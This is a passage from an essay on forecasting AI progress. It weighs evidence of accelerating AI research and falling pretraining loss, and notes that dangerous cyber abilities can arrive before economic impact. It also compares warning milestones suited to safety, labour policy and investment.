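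METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and it saw no bottleneck that would clearly stop further progress within a year. This is some evidence against Erdil and Barnett's view of computing power. But thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR as saying that its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026), so outsiders have to take much of the conclusion on trust.

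OpenAI's pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text, has recently been falling much faster. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analysed 13 OpenAI models and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year since February. A fall of 0.1 would take four and a half years at the old rate and less than eight months at the new one.

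OpenAI attributes the change mainly to long-term investment in research and computing and only partly to automation, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, so it doesn't follow that AI is making research seven times faster. gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then benefited from two years of human research all at once. If so, the steep fall could be a catch-up period that will soon end.

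Loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems by trial and error. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), for example, GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities.

These results support a real but uncertain speed-up in which people still provide most of the direction, but they don't show that the loop can sustain itself.

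### Dangers that need little automation

Some dangerous abilities can appear before AI has changed the economy or automated research. An AI that finds flaws in widely used software can help a programmer fix them or help a criminal break into thousands of companies. Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* cites a study that tested whether leading models could write a program to exploit a known, real-world flaw on the first attempt. Their success rate rose from below 10% to almost 30% during 2025.

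A wage-weighted task share would barely rise if AI learned to do everything that the specialists who look for such flaws do. If they earned 0.1% of all wages, the share would rise by 0.1 percentage points, and a test that sampled 1,000 tasks from the wage bill would include about one of theirs.

Automated research can also come too late to warn of some dangers. In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) classed the company's new models as "High" capability in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, but not in AI self-improvement. Safety forecasters therefore need a separate milestone and test for each dangerous ability.

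### Can economic milestones give an earlier signal?

Defenders of economic milestones can forecast when AI *could* do half of paid work, which leaves out the years firms take to install it. Karnofsky's jobs criterion and Davidson's scale already work this way. In the example with a point of no return in 2031, a feasibility milestone for economically useful AI would have been reached in 2028.

Feasibility still includes a limit on cost, which is useful for predicting what employers will do but not for judging safety. Kokotajlo imagines a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. No firm would use it for clerical work, so it would fail nearly every economic test, but a government might pay that much for strategic advice. A forecaster concerned with safety should ask what the best AI can do at any price a state or large company could afford.

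Another option is to use leading indicators, which tend to move before the event they are meant to predict. Kokotajlo agreed in 2020 that the market value of leading AI projects would be a much better guide than world output. Investors try to anticipate profits, so share prices can rise years before growth does. But prices can also rise because of a bubble, and secret government projects have no share price to track.

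METR's "expenditure horizon" applies economic reasoning to research itself. It is the budget up to which an AI achieves more improvement than a person for the same money. In the contest to speed up training, people spend about $2,500 for each 1% gain, and The Decoder reports that the six models' horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. If horizons reached the millions, a company would have a strong reason to hand whole research projects to AI, and the public could see this coming without waiting for growth statistics. However, one contest is too narrow to represent all AI research.

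Even an indicator that helps developers decide when to test more carefully, such as a model's loss, may not show which dangers to test for. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports that powerful abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics appeared once its models' loss fell below 0.8, and that nobody could have known this in advance. OpenAI expects more new abilities at a loss of around 0.7 but doesn't know what they will be.

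Most of these indicators are also available only if companies choose to publish them. OpenAI has called for a legal requirement to report signs of self-improvement, and METR (2026) recommended in May that Anthropic report more leading indicators. Without a legal requirement, a forecaster may have good data from one company and almost none from its closest rival.

### Which milestone suits which purpose?

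A milestone works as a warning only if it leaves people enough time to respond before the harm occurs. Suppose a government needs three years to set up a retraining programme, and clerks' pay will fall four years after AI can do their work. A feasibility milestone would leave a year to spare. A milestone based on pay would come too late to prepare, although it would be the better check on whether the programme was needed.

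| Purpose | What to forecast | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Each dangerous ability, at any affordable price, and the speed-up of AI research | Harm could come before wide use, and faster research leaves less time to respond |
| Labour policy | The share of paid work AI could do, then pay and hiring by occupation | The first gives time to prepare, and the second shows who needs help |
| Investment | Adoption, prices and profits in a particular market | A capable system earns nothing until customers pay for it |

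For safety, the threshold should be low because a false alarm usually does less harm than a missed one. A laboratory wastes some money by tightening its security a year early, but if it waits a year too long, thieves may already have stolen its model. However, a lower threshold also causes more false alarms, and people stop responding to alarms that go off too often.

Labour policy depends much more on which workers AI affects. An official planning for unemployment should consider whether AI is about to take over the work of 30,000 people or three million, and whether they live in the same few towns, but can largely ignore a model's pretraining loss. Erdil and Barnett usefully recommend that people plan for jobs disappearing over years or decades. They expect ordinary office skills, such as operating commercial software, to matter more for most jobs than brilliance at research.

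Investors can lose money even when they correctly predict what AI will be able to do, because adoption may come much later. An investor who correctly predicts that AI will be able to drive lorries in 2028 may still go bankrupt if regulators keep it off the roads until 2035. Even widespread adoption may not make investors much money, since competition may pass most of the gains on to customers. Someone investing in an AI company therefore needs a forecast of its profits, though for power stations a forecast of how much electricity data centres will buy may be enough.
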